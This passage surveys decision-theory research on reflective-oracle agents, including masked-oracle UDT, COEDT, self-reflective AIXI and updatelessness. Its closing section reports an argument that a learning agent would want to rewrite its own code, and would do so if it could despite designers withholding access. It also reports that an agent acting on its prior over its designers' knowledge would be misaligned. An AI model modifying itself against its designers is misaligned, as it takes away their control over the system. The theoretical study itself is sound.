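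The agent refuses to pay when the coin is mathematical, as modal UDT does. Suppose W computes a digit of pi instead of flipping a coin, and the digit is one for which the agent is asked to pay. The masks change the agent's action but not the digit, so both runs reach the same side and differ only in the loss of $100.

### Policies that the comparison leaves out

E compares only two definite answers to one query, not all policies. The absent-minded driver problem shows one limitation of this. To get home, the driver must continue at the first of two identical intersections and exit at the second. Let 1 mean "continue", and let W call (E, ½) once at each intersection. The driver continues twice under O₁ and exits at once under O₀, so neither run gets the driver home. D is therefore 0 and P(E = 1) is exactly ½, so the oracle may answer 1 with any probability q.

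Because the two calls are independent, the driver gets home with probability q × (1 − q). This is a quarter if q is ½, but zero if the oracle always gives the same answer, which is just as consistent with the oracle being reflective. Modal UDT reached a quarter because its list of policies included reactions to a coin. The general definition of a mask allows an override with any probability, so a longer comparison could find the policy with q = ½, but Taylor's formula does not include that comparison.

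A second gap appears when the agent has different observations and uses a different query for each. Take the coordination game that exposed the flaw in UDT 1.0, where the agent earns the sum it names only if it names the same sum on heads and tails. Suppose the heads query masks only itself, and s is the probability that the tails query leads to "$20". Then "$20" is worth 20s and "$10" is worth 10(1 − s), and the same holds with heads and tails exchanged. There are three solutions:

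| Probability of answering "$20" on each side | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | $20 |
| 0 | $10 |
| ⅓ | about $6.67 |

An agent with the wrong oracle gets $10 or less, and changing the oracle's answer to either query alone would not increase the payoff. The recipe, applied one query at a time, is therefore a version of UDT 1.0. To match UDT 1.1, the agent would have to override both answers together and compare all four combinations.

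### A small change in how the predictor asks

Taylor found that one extra step in the prediction brings back two-boxing. Suppose the predictor queries the oracle about the agent's program A instead of making the agent's query. The prediction is now y = O(A, ½), where A() = O(E, ½).

In reality this predictor is just as accurate. If the agent always takes both boxes, A always outputs 1, so a reflective oracle must answer 1 when asked about A. But the masks overwrite only the answer to (E, ½). In both of E's runs, the call about A goes to the original oracle, so y does not depend on the override. D is then $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes. The prediction is 1, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

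The same calculation covers several kinds of predictor:

| How the predictor forms y | Payoff under O₁ | Payoff under O₀ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls O(E, ½) | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | one box |
| Runs A() | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | one box |
| Calls O(A, ½) | $1,000 | $0 | both boxes |
| Calls O(E, 0.4) | $1,000 | $0 | both boxes |

Running A() is harmless because A runs inside W, where the mask intercepts the call to (E, ½). In the last row, the predictor queries the agent's own comparison program with a different threshold, so the mask does not affect this query. E outputs 1 with probability 0.5005, above 0.4, so the prediction is "both boxes". With a threshold of 0.6, the predictor would wrongly predict "one box", and the agent would get $1,001,000. This error is possible because the probability of E measures how much better one action looks, not how likely the agent is to take it.

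Modal UDT also does well against a predictor that runs it and badly against one that relies on proofs, but for a different reason. It does badly because the predictor fails to prove some true facts about it. Taylor's agent does badly even though the predictor that calls O(A, ½) forecasts it correctly, because the agent evaluates its options as if the forecast were fixed.

### Equivalent programs

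The agent's opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might instead run E′, a program identical to E except for one useless instruction. The two programs are logically equivalent and their outputs have the same probabilities, but the world program gets the second move from (E′, ½), which the first player's mask does not change. Each player calculates that defecting gains it 1, so both defect and get −9 when they could have had 0. As jessicata summarised the problem in March 2015, the agent acts as if its decision determines only the actions of exact copies.

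Adding a useless instruction to a program makes no difference to Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based agent, because PA can prove that the program acts the same with or without it. This holds only for programs that are provably equivalent, so two versions of modal UDT that try their actions in different orders can still fail to cooperate.

A mask identifies a query by the text of the program in it, while a proof identifies an action by everything PA can show to be equivalent to it. With proofs, an untaken action can imply an absurd outcome because it is provably false. The mask avoids this because E obtains the outcome by running the world program. However, the masked oracle describes an inconsistent world. In the third row of the table above, O₀ makes A take one box every time but still answers that A takes both.

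### An override that stays reflective

The obvious repair is to replace O₁ and O₀ with reflective oracles that give the chosen answer to (E, ½) and otherwise resemble O as closely as possible. Any program that queries the oracle about the agent would then get an answer consistent with the action set by the override.

Taylor points out that such oracles may not exist. For example, every reflective oracle must answer 1 at threshold ½ about a program that always outputs 1. The agent's own query can also have a fixed answer. In the first version of Newcomb's problem, E outputs 1 with probability 0.001 whatever the oracle, because the masks replace both calls in W. Every reflective oracle therefore answers 0 to (E, ½), so there is no reflective oracle under which the agent takes both boxes. Meeting the requirement would take a world where the agent takes the worse action and the oracle is still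 right about the agent's reasons.

Taylor thinks this resembles the problem solved by the chicken rule, which stops PA from ruling out any of the agent's actions. She suggests that one might construct E so that the required oracle always exists, but she doesn't know how to do this or how well the idea would carry over from logic to probabilities. If this worked, it would give a version of UDT that one could compute by finding Nash equilibria.

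The existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues guarantees only that there are two oracles, R₁ and R₀, that answer 1 and 0 respectively to (E, ½) and are correct about every other query. In the version with the extra step, A always outputs 1 under R₁, so R₁ must answer 1 about A, and the payoff is $1,000. Under R₀, R₀ must answer 0 about A, and the payoff is $1,000,000. An agent that compared these two runs would take one box.

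E could imitate R₁ using only O. It would rewrite each program M as a program M\* that runs M, gives it the answer 1 whenever it calls (E, ½), and replaces every other call (K, p) with (K\*, p). When the world program calls the oracle about M, E would call O about M\* instead. O is reflective about M\*, so its answer is correct for M in a world where the agent's query always gets the answer 1. E could imitate R₀ in the same way, using 0 in place of 1.

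This weaker repair extends the change to programs that call the agent's query, but not to every program that computes the same thing. Suppose the first player in the Prisoner's Dilemma uses R₁ and R₀, while its opponent is still a masking agent with its own query. The opponent calculates that defecting gains it 1, whichever move R₁ or R₀ fixes for the first player. It defects under both oracles, so the first player defects too.

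R₁ and R₀ may also disagree about things that have nothing to do with the agent. For the program N() = O(N, ½), a reflective oracle may always answer 1 or always answer 0. If the world pays an extra million whenever the answer about N is 1, and R₁ answers 1 while R₀ answers 0, the agent will attribute the million to its own action. Requiring the new oracles to resemble O is meant to exclude such cases, but this needs a definition of resemblance that separates an action's consequences from accidental differences between oracles.

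### Choosing the oracle instead of changing it

Different programs can also cooperate without any override if the oracle selects a cooperative outcome. For example, two players can each use the oracle to estimate the other's probability of cooperating, then cooperate with that same probability. Every shared probability from 0 to 1 is then a consistent solution, and mutual cooperation is the best one for both players. A "cooperative oracle" is a reflective oracle that selects solutions that can't be improved for one player without harming another.

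The definition has to specify whose interests count. If a jailer wants the prisoners to serve as long as possible, every change that helps the prisoners harms the jailer, and no outcome is better than any other by this standard. Following the oracle calls solves this by showing that the prisoners' strategies and payoffs depend on each other but not on the jailer, so the jailer's interests don't count in their game. Proof sketches indicate that suitable oracles exist, at least as limits of oracles that satisfy the condition for finitely many players.

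This solves only part of the problem, because it does not determine which strategy a player should use. Two causal agents still defect under a cooperative oracle, since mutual defection is the only equilibrium the oracle can choose. The copying strategy also has flaws. It cooperates with a player who always cooperates, and against a player who cooperates slightly less often than it does, the only consistent solution is that both always defect. Like FairBot, it is a strategy for one game and does not derive its choice from the payoffs.

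### Conditioning on logical facts

Christiano suggested another way to build an updateless agent, which is to give it axioms that describe the reflective oracle and let it use the oracle to assign probabilities to mathematical statements about programs, including itself. The agent can then evaluate an action a by conditioning on the statement "this program outputs a". If the axioms imply that another program has the same output, conditioning should change the expected output of both, so equivalent programs and indirect predictions would no longer need special treatment.

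This would fill in the function that Wei Dai called "mathematical intuition" and left unspecified. Christiano was unsure whether a reflective oracle could do anything here that a halting oracle can't. If the first plan failed, he thought one might restrict the agent to simpler statements, such as claims that a program halts, or use the oracle for hints about how an idealised mathematical intuition should work. He reported that most people were not optimistic about evaluating actions by conditioning, but it was still his leading candidate. He thought the question was hard to settle because the answer seemed to depend on how the agent assigns probabilities.

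The difficulty is greatest for actions that the agent is almost sure not to take. As the probability of an action approaches zero, the expected utility conditional on it becomes unstable. One proposal is to maximize

expected utility given a − T × log(probability of a),

for some small positive constant T. The second term is a bonus that grows without limit as an action becomes less likely. With T = 0.01 and natural logarithms, an action of probability 0.001 gets a bonus of about 0.07. The bonus works as a gradual form of the chicken rule.

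## Conditioning on one's own action with an oracle

If an evidential agent is certain it won't take an action, the expected utility of that action is undefined. In 2018 Taylor proposed a solution called conditional-oracle evidential decision theory (COEDT), which requires the agent's beliefs to be the limit of slightly random beliefs that give every action a small nonzero probability. The agent in Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) avoids the problem with a prior that gives every possible action a nonzero probability.

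### A low estimate that nothing corrects

With an ordinary reflective oracle, an evidential agent in the 5-and-10 problem can get stuck at five dollars. Score the $10 as 1 and the $5 as 0, and let x be the probability that the agent takes the ten. The agent wants to know whether P(U = 1 | ten) is greater than P(U = 1 | five). Multiplying out the denominators turns this into

P(U = 1 and ten) × P(five) > P(U = 1 and five) × P(ten).

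A program can estimate both products from independent runs of the world and the agent, and the agent can query the oracle about that program. The left side is x(1 − x) and the right side is 0. If x lies strictly between 0 and 1, the left side is larger, so the oracle must answer "ten", which makes x equal to 1, a contradiction. If x is 0 or 1, both sides are 0 and the oracle may give either answer. There are therefore two consistent solutions, one in which the agent always takes the ten and one in which it always takes the five.

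The second solution is fragile. If the agent had even a one-in-a-million chance of taking the ten, its estimates would be exactly right and it would take the ten. Taylor proposed excluding such solutions.

A chicken rule, which would also keep x away from 0, works for agents that use proofs but not for agents that use oracles. Suppose an agent takes the ten exactly when its probability of taking the ten is 0. If that probability is 0, the agent is certain to take the ten, and if it is positive, the agent never does. No probability is consistent with this rule, so no oracle can report the probability correctly. Proof-based agents can use the rule because PA doesn't prove every truth about them.

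### Conditional oracles

Take a finite set of programs that always halt with output 0 or 1 and may call an oracle about programs in the set. A query consists of four of these programs, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, and concerns which of two conditional probabilities is greater:

P(m₁ = 1 | n₁ = 1) or P(m₂ = 1 | n₂ = 1).

A conditional oracle is a function that assigns the answer 1 (for the first) or 0 (for the second) to every query. There are finitely many such functions, and a conditional oracle distribution gives each a probability. To run the programs, one draws a single oracle from the distribution and uses it throughout the run. Repeated calls about the same query therefore return the same answer, whereas an ordinary reflective oracle answers each call independently.

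A distribution over conditional oracles is fully mixed if every conditional oracle has positive probability. Under such a distribution, an agent whose action is the oracle's answer to some query takes each of its actions with positive probability.

For two distributions D and D′ over oracles, D′ is correct about D if an oracle drawn from D′ always picks the greater of the two conditional probabilities, as calculated with oracles drawn from D. If the two are equal, or if a condition has probability zero under D, any answer is correct. The zero-probability exception lets the agent get stuck, so Taylor adds a stronger relation. D leads to D′ if there are fully mixed distributions D₁, D₂, … that approach D, and distributions D′₁, D′₂, … that approach D′, with each D′ₖ correct about Dₖ. D also leads to any weighted average of such D′. A distribution is reflective if it leads to itself.

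Kakutani's theorem again shows that a reflective distribution exists. The distributions over finitely many oracles form a compact, convex set, so we still have to check only the theorem's conditions on the map from each distribution D to the set of distributions D leads to.

- The set is never empty. Mixing D with a 1/k share of the uniform distribution gives a fully mixed Dₖ. Some D′ₖ is correct about Dₖ, since one can settle each query separately and toss a coin where either answer is allowed. A subsequence of the D′ₖ converges, and D leads to its limit.
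- The set is convex because it includes all weighted averages.
- The graph is closed. The limits form a closed set by construction, and averaging keeps it closed because every average needs only a bounded number of points.

The map therefore has a fixed point, which is a reflective distribution.

### Why the agent takes the ten dollars

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent's query compares the probability of getting utility 1 given that the agent takes the ten with the probability given that it takes the five. Let D be any reflective distribution.

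1. D is an average of finitely many distributions. Each is the limit of a sequence D′₁, D′₂, … in which D′ₖ is correct about some fully mixed Dₖ.
2. Some conditional oracles make the agent take the ten and others make it take the five. All of them have positive probability under Dₖ, so both conditional probabilities are defined.
3. Under Dₖ, the chance of utility 1 is 1 given the ten and 0 given the five, however rarely the agent takes the ten.
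4. D′ₖ is correct about Dₖ, so its oracles all answer "ten".
5. The same is true of the limits, and of their average D.

So the agent takes the $10 under every reflective distribution.

Taylor compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which the game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. A Nash equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy is still a best response when everyone makes every possible mistake with some tiny positive probability, for at least one way of shrinking those probabilities to zero. In both theories the mistakes disappear in the limit, and a COEDT agent takes the ten with probability 1. COEDT uses nearby distributions, in which the agent occasionally takes the five, to determine what would happen if it did. These distributions are not themselves reflective, as Taylor acknowledged, and this causes trouble in other problems.

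### Mistakes that go together

The definition of "leads to" requires only that some suitable sequence of fully mixed distributions exists, and doesn't restrict which mistakes occur together. Taylor noticed the consequences after publishing the theory, when she looked again at agents with three actions.

She had built such an agent out of two sub-agents. The first either takes action 1 or passes control to the second, which chooses between actions 2 and 3. She had expected the small probabilities to prevent a familiar failure, in which the first sub-agent never passes control because it expects a bad choice, and the second has no reason to choose well because it never gets control. But suppose that action 1 is worth 0, action 2 is worth ½ and action 3 is worth 1. The following fully mixed distribution is close to one in which the agent always gets ½:

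| First sub-agent | Second sub-agent | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes control | action 2 | 0.9898 | ½ |
| takes action 1 | action 3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| passes control | action 3 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| takes action 1 | action 2 | 0.0001 | 0 |

When the second sub-agent picks action 3, the first has almost always taken action 1 already. The expected utility given action 3 is therefore 0.0001 / 0.0101, or about 0.01, against about 0.5 given action 2. A correct oracle's answers lead the second sub-agent to pick action 2 and the first to pass control, since passing control is worth about 0.5 and action 1 is worth nothing. If we replace 0.01 with ε and 0.0001 with ε², both answers stay the same as ε shrinks to zero. The agent therefore has a reflective solution in which it always gets a utility of ½, although it could get 1.

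The first sub-agent in effect threatens to take action 1 if the second picks action 3. Carrying out the threat would be irrational and has probability zero, yet the threat determines the outcome. Taylor considers this a serious problem for sequences of decisions and for games in which all players have the same payoff. Queries with more than two possible answers would let a single agent compare all three actions at once, but they wouldn't help when the decisions really are separate.

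Selten's definition makes the players' mistakes independent, so the first sub-agent would take action 1 equally rarely whatever the second did, and the second would pick action 3. But correlated mistakes are sometimes useful. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem queries the oracle about whether the agent is more likely to take both boxes or one, instead of repeating the agent's own query. If mistakes are independent, the agent's choice carries no information about the forecast, and taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. Allowing correlated mistakes adds a one-boxing solution, supported by nearby distributions in which the forecast usually changes when the agent's choice does. Two-boxing remains a solution too, so allowing correlation doesn't settle the choice.

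Correlated mistakes can mislead even an agent with two actions. In a variant of the 5-and-10 problem, the ten pays nothing if the oracle makes an elementary error, such as answering that a program that always outputs 0 is more likely to output 1 than a program that always outputs 1. A reflective distribution never makes this error, so the ten is worth $10. But in some nearby distributions, the agent almost never takes the ten unless the oracle is also making the error. The expected payoff conditional on taking the ten is then close to zero, so a correct oracle answers "five". Always taking the five is therefore a reflective solution, alongside always taking the ten. This is a version of Troll Bridge, with a faulty oracle in place of inconsistent arithmetic.

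### Whether COEDT is updateless

COEDT specifies how to condition on an action, and whether it is updateless depends on what else the agent conditions on. In counterfactual mugging, let the agent's action be its policy, and let the world program toss the coin and call the agent's query on both sides. Payoffs run from −$100 to $10,000, which we can rescale to utilities from 0 to 1. Under every fully mixed distribution,

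- a policy of paying yields $4,950 on average, or a utility of 0.5;
- a policy of refusing yields $0, or a utility of about 0.01.

The proof for the $10 now applies without change, and the agent pays under every reflective distribution.

If the agent also conditions on having seen tails, only the runs in which the coin lands tails count. Paying then has a utility of 0 and refusing still has about 0.01, so the agent refuses under every reflective distribution. COEDT is therefore updateless when the agent conditions only on its policy. As with masked oracles, conditioning only on the policy isn't enough if the coin is a digit of pi, because every run of the world program computes the same digit.

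### An agent that predicts itself

A COEDT agent is given the program of its world, whereas Wyeth's agent must learn about its world from experience. Wyeth's agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI predicts its percepts (observations and rewards) using a weighted mixture of all computable environments, and it plans the actions that maximize its expected reward. It treats its own actions as an input from outside the environment, so it has no beliefs about what it will do.

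Wyeth's agent instead uses a single mixture ξ to predict the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂… of actions and percepts. Given the history h so far, it chooses the action a that maximizes

E_ξ[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h, a],

where the r's are rewards and the γ's are discount weights. It plans only one step ahead. It chooses the present action, but it predicts its later actions in the same way that it predicts everything else. Wyeth calls this agent self-reflective AIXI.

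Solomonoff induction in its original form is a poor choice for ξ because the agent's actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis in that mixture, so the agent might never learn to predict them. Wyeth therefore uses reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction, or rOSI, whose hypotheses may call a reflective oracle. The agent is itself a program that calls the oracle, so the mixture includes a hypothesis that describes it correctly. If the environment is also such a program, the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs.

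An agent can also keep separate mixtures for its policy and the environment, as Self-AIXI does. Wyeth shows that this makes little difference with a reflective oracle, because each approach assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other does. An agent of either kind can therefore learn what the other kind assumes from the start.

No finite history has probability zero under rOSI, because one hypothesis in the mixture generates every symbol uniformly at random. If this hypothesis has weight w and there are k possible symbols, a history of n symbols has probability at least w/kⁿ. The agent can therefore condition on any action, even after it has read its own source code and become almost certain of what it will do.

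The resulting estimate is well defined but may still be wrong. Suppose an agent facing the $5 and $10 bills gives probability 0.99 to a hypothesis in which it takes the five, 0.0099 to one in which it takes the ten and gets nothing, and 0.0001 to one in which it takes the ten and gets $10. Given that it takes the ten, it expects 0.0001 / 0.01 × $10 = $0.10. It takes the five, as predicted, and never finds out what the ten is worth. A COEDT agent avoids this mistake because it knows the payoffs, so its estimate is right even when its probability of taking the ten is tiny. According to Wyeth, it is an open question what happens to self-reflective AIXI as learning drives the probability of an action toward zero.

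One-step planning has an advantage when an agent doesn't fully control its later actions. For example, a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site might find that radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering these rooms, each time planning to behave properly once inside. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from experience that it misbehaves there, and stay out. But it doesn't correct every fault. If a fault always swaps two commands, the agent still issues the command it wants carried out, and the robot carries out the other one.

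### Sink or swim

The same feature can make the agent distrust itself without good reason. In an example that Wyeth credits to the forum contributor Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Reaching the other island is worth 1, staying ½, and drowning 0. An agent that plans both moves together jumps in and swims. A one-step agent has to predict what it will do in the water. If it expects to swim with probability q, jumping has expected value q, so it stays unless q is above ½. If it stays, it gains no experience that could correct a low q.

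Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself avoids such failures. Let ψ be the true environment, which he assumes is deterministic, and let π be the agent's policy. He wanted to show that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that π is within ε of optimal whenever ξ gives weight at least 1 − δ to the combination of ψ and π. An agent that picks the best action at each step, and expects to go on doing so, would then do nearly as well as one that plans everything in advance.

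Wyeth later added a notice to the post saying that the theorem is currently broken. The proof assumes that the agent values each future situation at least as highly as the best action available there would justify, give or take a small error. This step fails because the agent can underestimate actions that it doesn't take. Wyeth thinks cooperative oracles might help repair the proof, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

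A version of sink or swim supports this doubt. Suppose the agent's policy is to stay on the island but to swim if it is in the water. Let ξ give weight 0.99 to the true environment combined with this policy, and nearly all the rest to the same environment combined with a policy of jumping and sinking. Conditioning on a jump eliminates the first hypothesis, since that policy never jumps, and leaves the second, which predicts drowning. The agent therefore stays, as its policy prescribes, and gets ½ instead of 1. Raising 0.99 to 0.999999 makes no difference. Choosing a cooperative oracle wouldn't help here either, because the low estimate comes from the prior and the oracle has no freedom in how it answers.

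### Cooperation between similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (late 2025) applies the same kind of joint prediction to several agents. Each agent has a mixture of hypotheses about its "universe", which includes its own policy and its surroundings. An agent's action is then evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what other agents will do. The main version of the agent plans all its later actions, while another version plans one step ahead, as Wyeth's does.

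In the paper's main example, two identical agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and care only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical. Each starts with probability α that the other follows the same policy as itself, and probability 1 − α that the two policies are independent draws from some large class. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy from this class defects in each of the first k rounds if its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the first hypothesis has weight αmₖ and the second has weight (1 − α)mₖ², so the probability that the other agent is a copy is

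p = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

Let c be the probability that an independent opponent cooperates in the next round. A copy cooperates exactly when the agent does, so the two actions are worth

- cooperate: 2p + 2(1 − p)c,
- defect: p + (1 − p)(1 + 2c) = 1 + 2(1 − p)c.

Cooperating is better exactly when p > ½, which means α > mₖ / (1 + mₖ).

Suppose α is 0.25 and the values of mₖ for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The thresholds for α are then 0.5, 0.375, about 0.29 and about 0.23. Both agents defect for three rounds, then cooperate from the fourth round on, because by then each considers the other more likely to be a copy than not. If mₖ never falls far enough, they defect forever. The paper suggests that a prior favoring simple universes supports a large α, since a description of two identical agents has to specify their policy only once.

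The general theorem concerns repeated games in which the agents see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. It assumes that each agent's mixture gives positive probability to the true universe and to every history. Play then approaches what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal under its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its action indicates about the others, and these beliefs correctly predict what happens. If all the agents also start with the same mixture, play approaches an embedded equilibrium, in which they all use the same distribution to judge what an untaken action would indicate.

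The definition of an exact equilibrium handles actions of probability zero with limits much like Taylor's. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose an agent's beliefs are the limit, as ε goes to zero, of distributions that give probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. The agent then expects the other to defect if it defects, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. If the ε went instead to cases in which the agent defects and the other cooperates, the agent would expect 3 from defecting, and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. The shared distribution in an embedded equilibrium makes the choice of where to put the ε explicit, but someone still has to make that choice.

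As with other Bayesian players, the results are much weaker if the agents also have to learn the payoffs. Any combination of deterministic policies is then a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs.

The paper is also relevant to sink or swim. The original argument that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally relies on a technical condition that limits how much worse the agent expects to behave after an action it wouldn't normally take. Wyeth objects that this condition nearly assumes the conclusion, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures. The paper avoids the condition by having the agent plan more steps ahead over time. When it plans two steps ahead, the agent considers jumping and swimming together, and jumps. But within those steps it assumes it will do what it plans, so it loses some of the one-step agent's ability to foresee its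 own malfunctions.

In rOSI, hypotheses may call a reflective oracle. The paper extends this approach to its own agents and adds an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a predictor whose hypotheses may call the predictor itself, so they can describe universes containing agents that rely on it. The paper proves that such a predictor exists.

### When to stop updating

Neither self-reflective AIXI nor the agents in this paper are updateless, because they condition on everything they have seen. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a later post by Wyeth, gives an example. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it offers the agent $10. On heads, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have left the $10 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of leaving the $10 has an expected value of $500, and a policy of taking it has an expected value of $5. Once the agent has seen tails,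 its history rules out every hypothesis in which the coin landed heads. Taking the money is then worth $10 and leaving it is worth nothing, so the agent takes it. If the agent could bind itself before the toss, it would commit to leaving the money.

An agent that can modify itself would therefore make itself updateless about future events, and defenders of UDT conclude that we might as well build it that way from the start. Wyeth extends his criticism in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* with an objection meant to hold even for agents with unlimited computing power. An updateless agent with a broad prior gives up money in this world for gains in worlds its designers already know are not real. If the designers know that the coin landed tails, they have no reason to build an agent that leaves the $10. He concludes that agents should keep updating at least until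 they know more than their designers.

Wyeth also predicts that agents which stop updating too early will lose out to those that learn first, but he does not prove it. He adds that if such an agent did succeed, it would be misaligned with its designers, because it would always act on its prior rather than on what they know.

An updating agent still wants to modify itself, and *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* offers two responses. Designers could deny the agent access to its own code until it reaches roughly human intelligence, or they could design it not to want the change, for instance by giving it a prior that makes it cautious about self-modification or by making it trust only its designers to alter its code. Under the first response, the agent would still change itself if it could. Wyeth doesn't mind this, since he thinks an agent that is part of the world can never fully trust its later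 selves.

Wyeth doesn't reject UDT altogether. He thinks people who want to adopt it should start from a reasonably recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know at that moment. Someone who does so after seeing tails takes the $10 this time but leaves it if Omega makes the same offer about a later toss. Like Demski's open-minded updatelessness, this moves the disagreement from whether to be updateless to which prior to use. Wyeth doesn't consider the question urgent for people, because he thinks that problems like Newcomb's hardly ever occur in real life and that evidential decision theory is an excellent approximation in practice.
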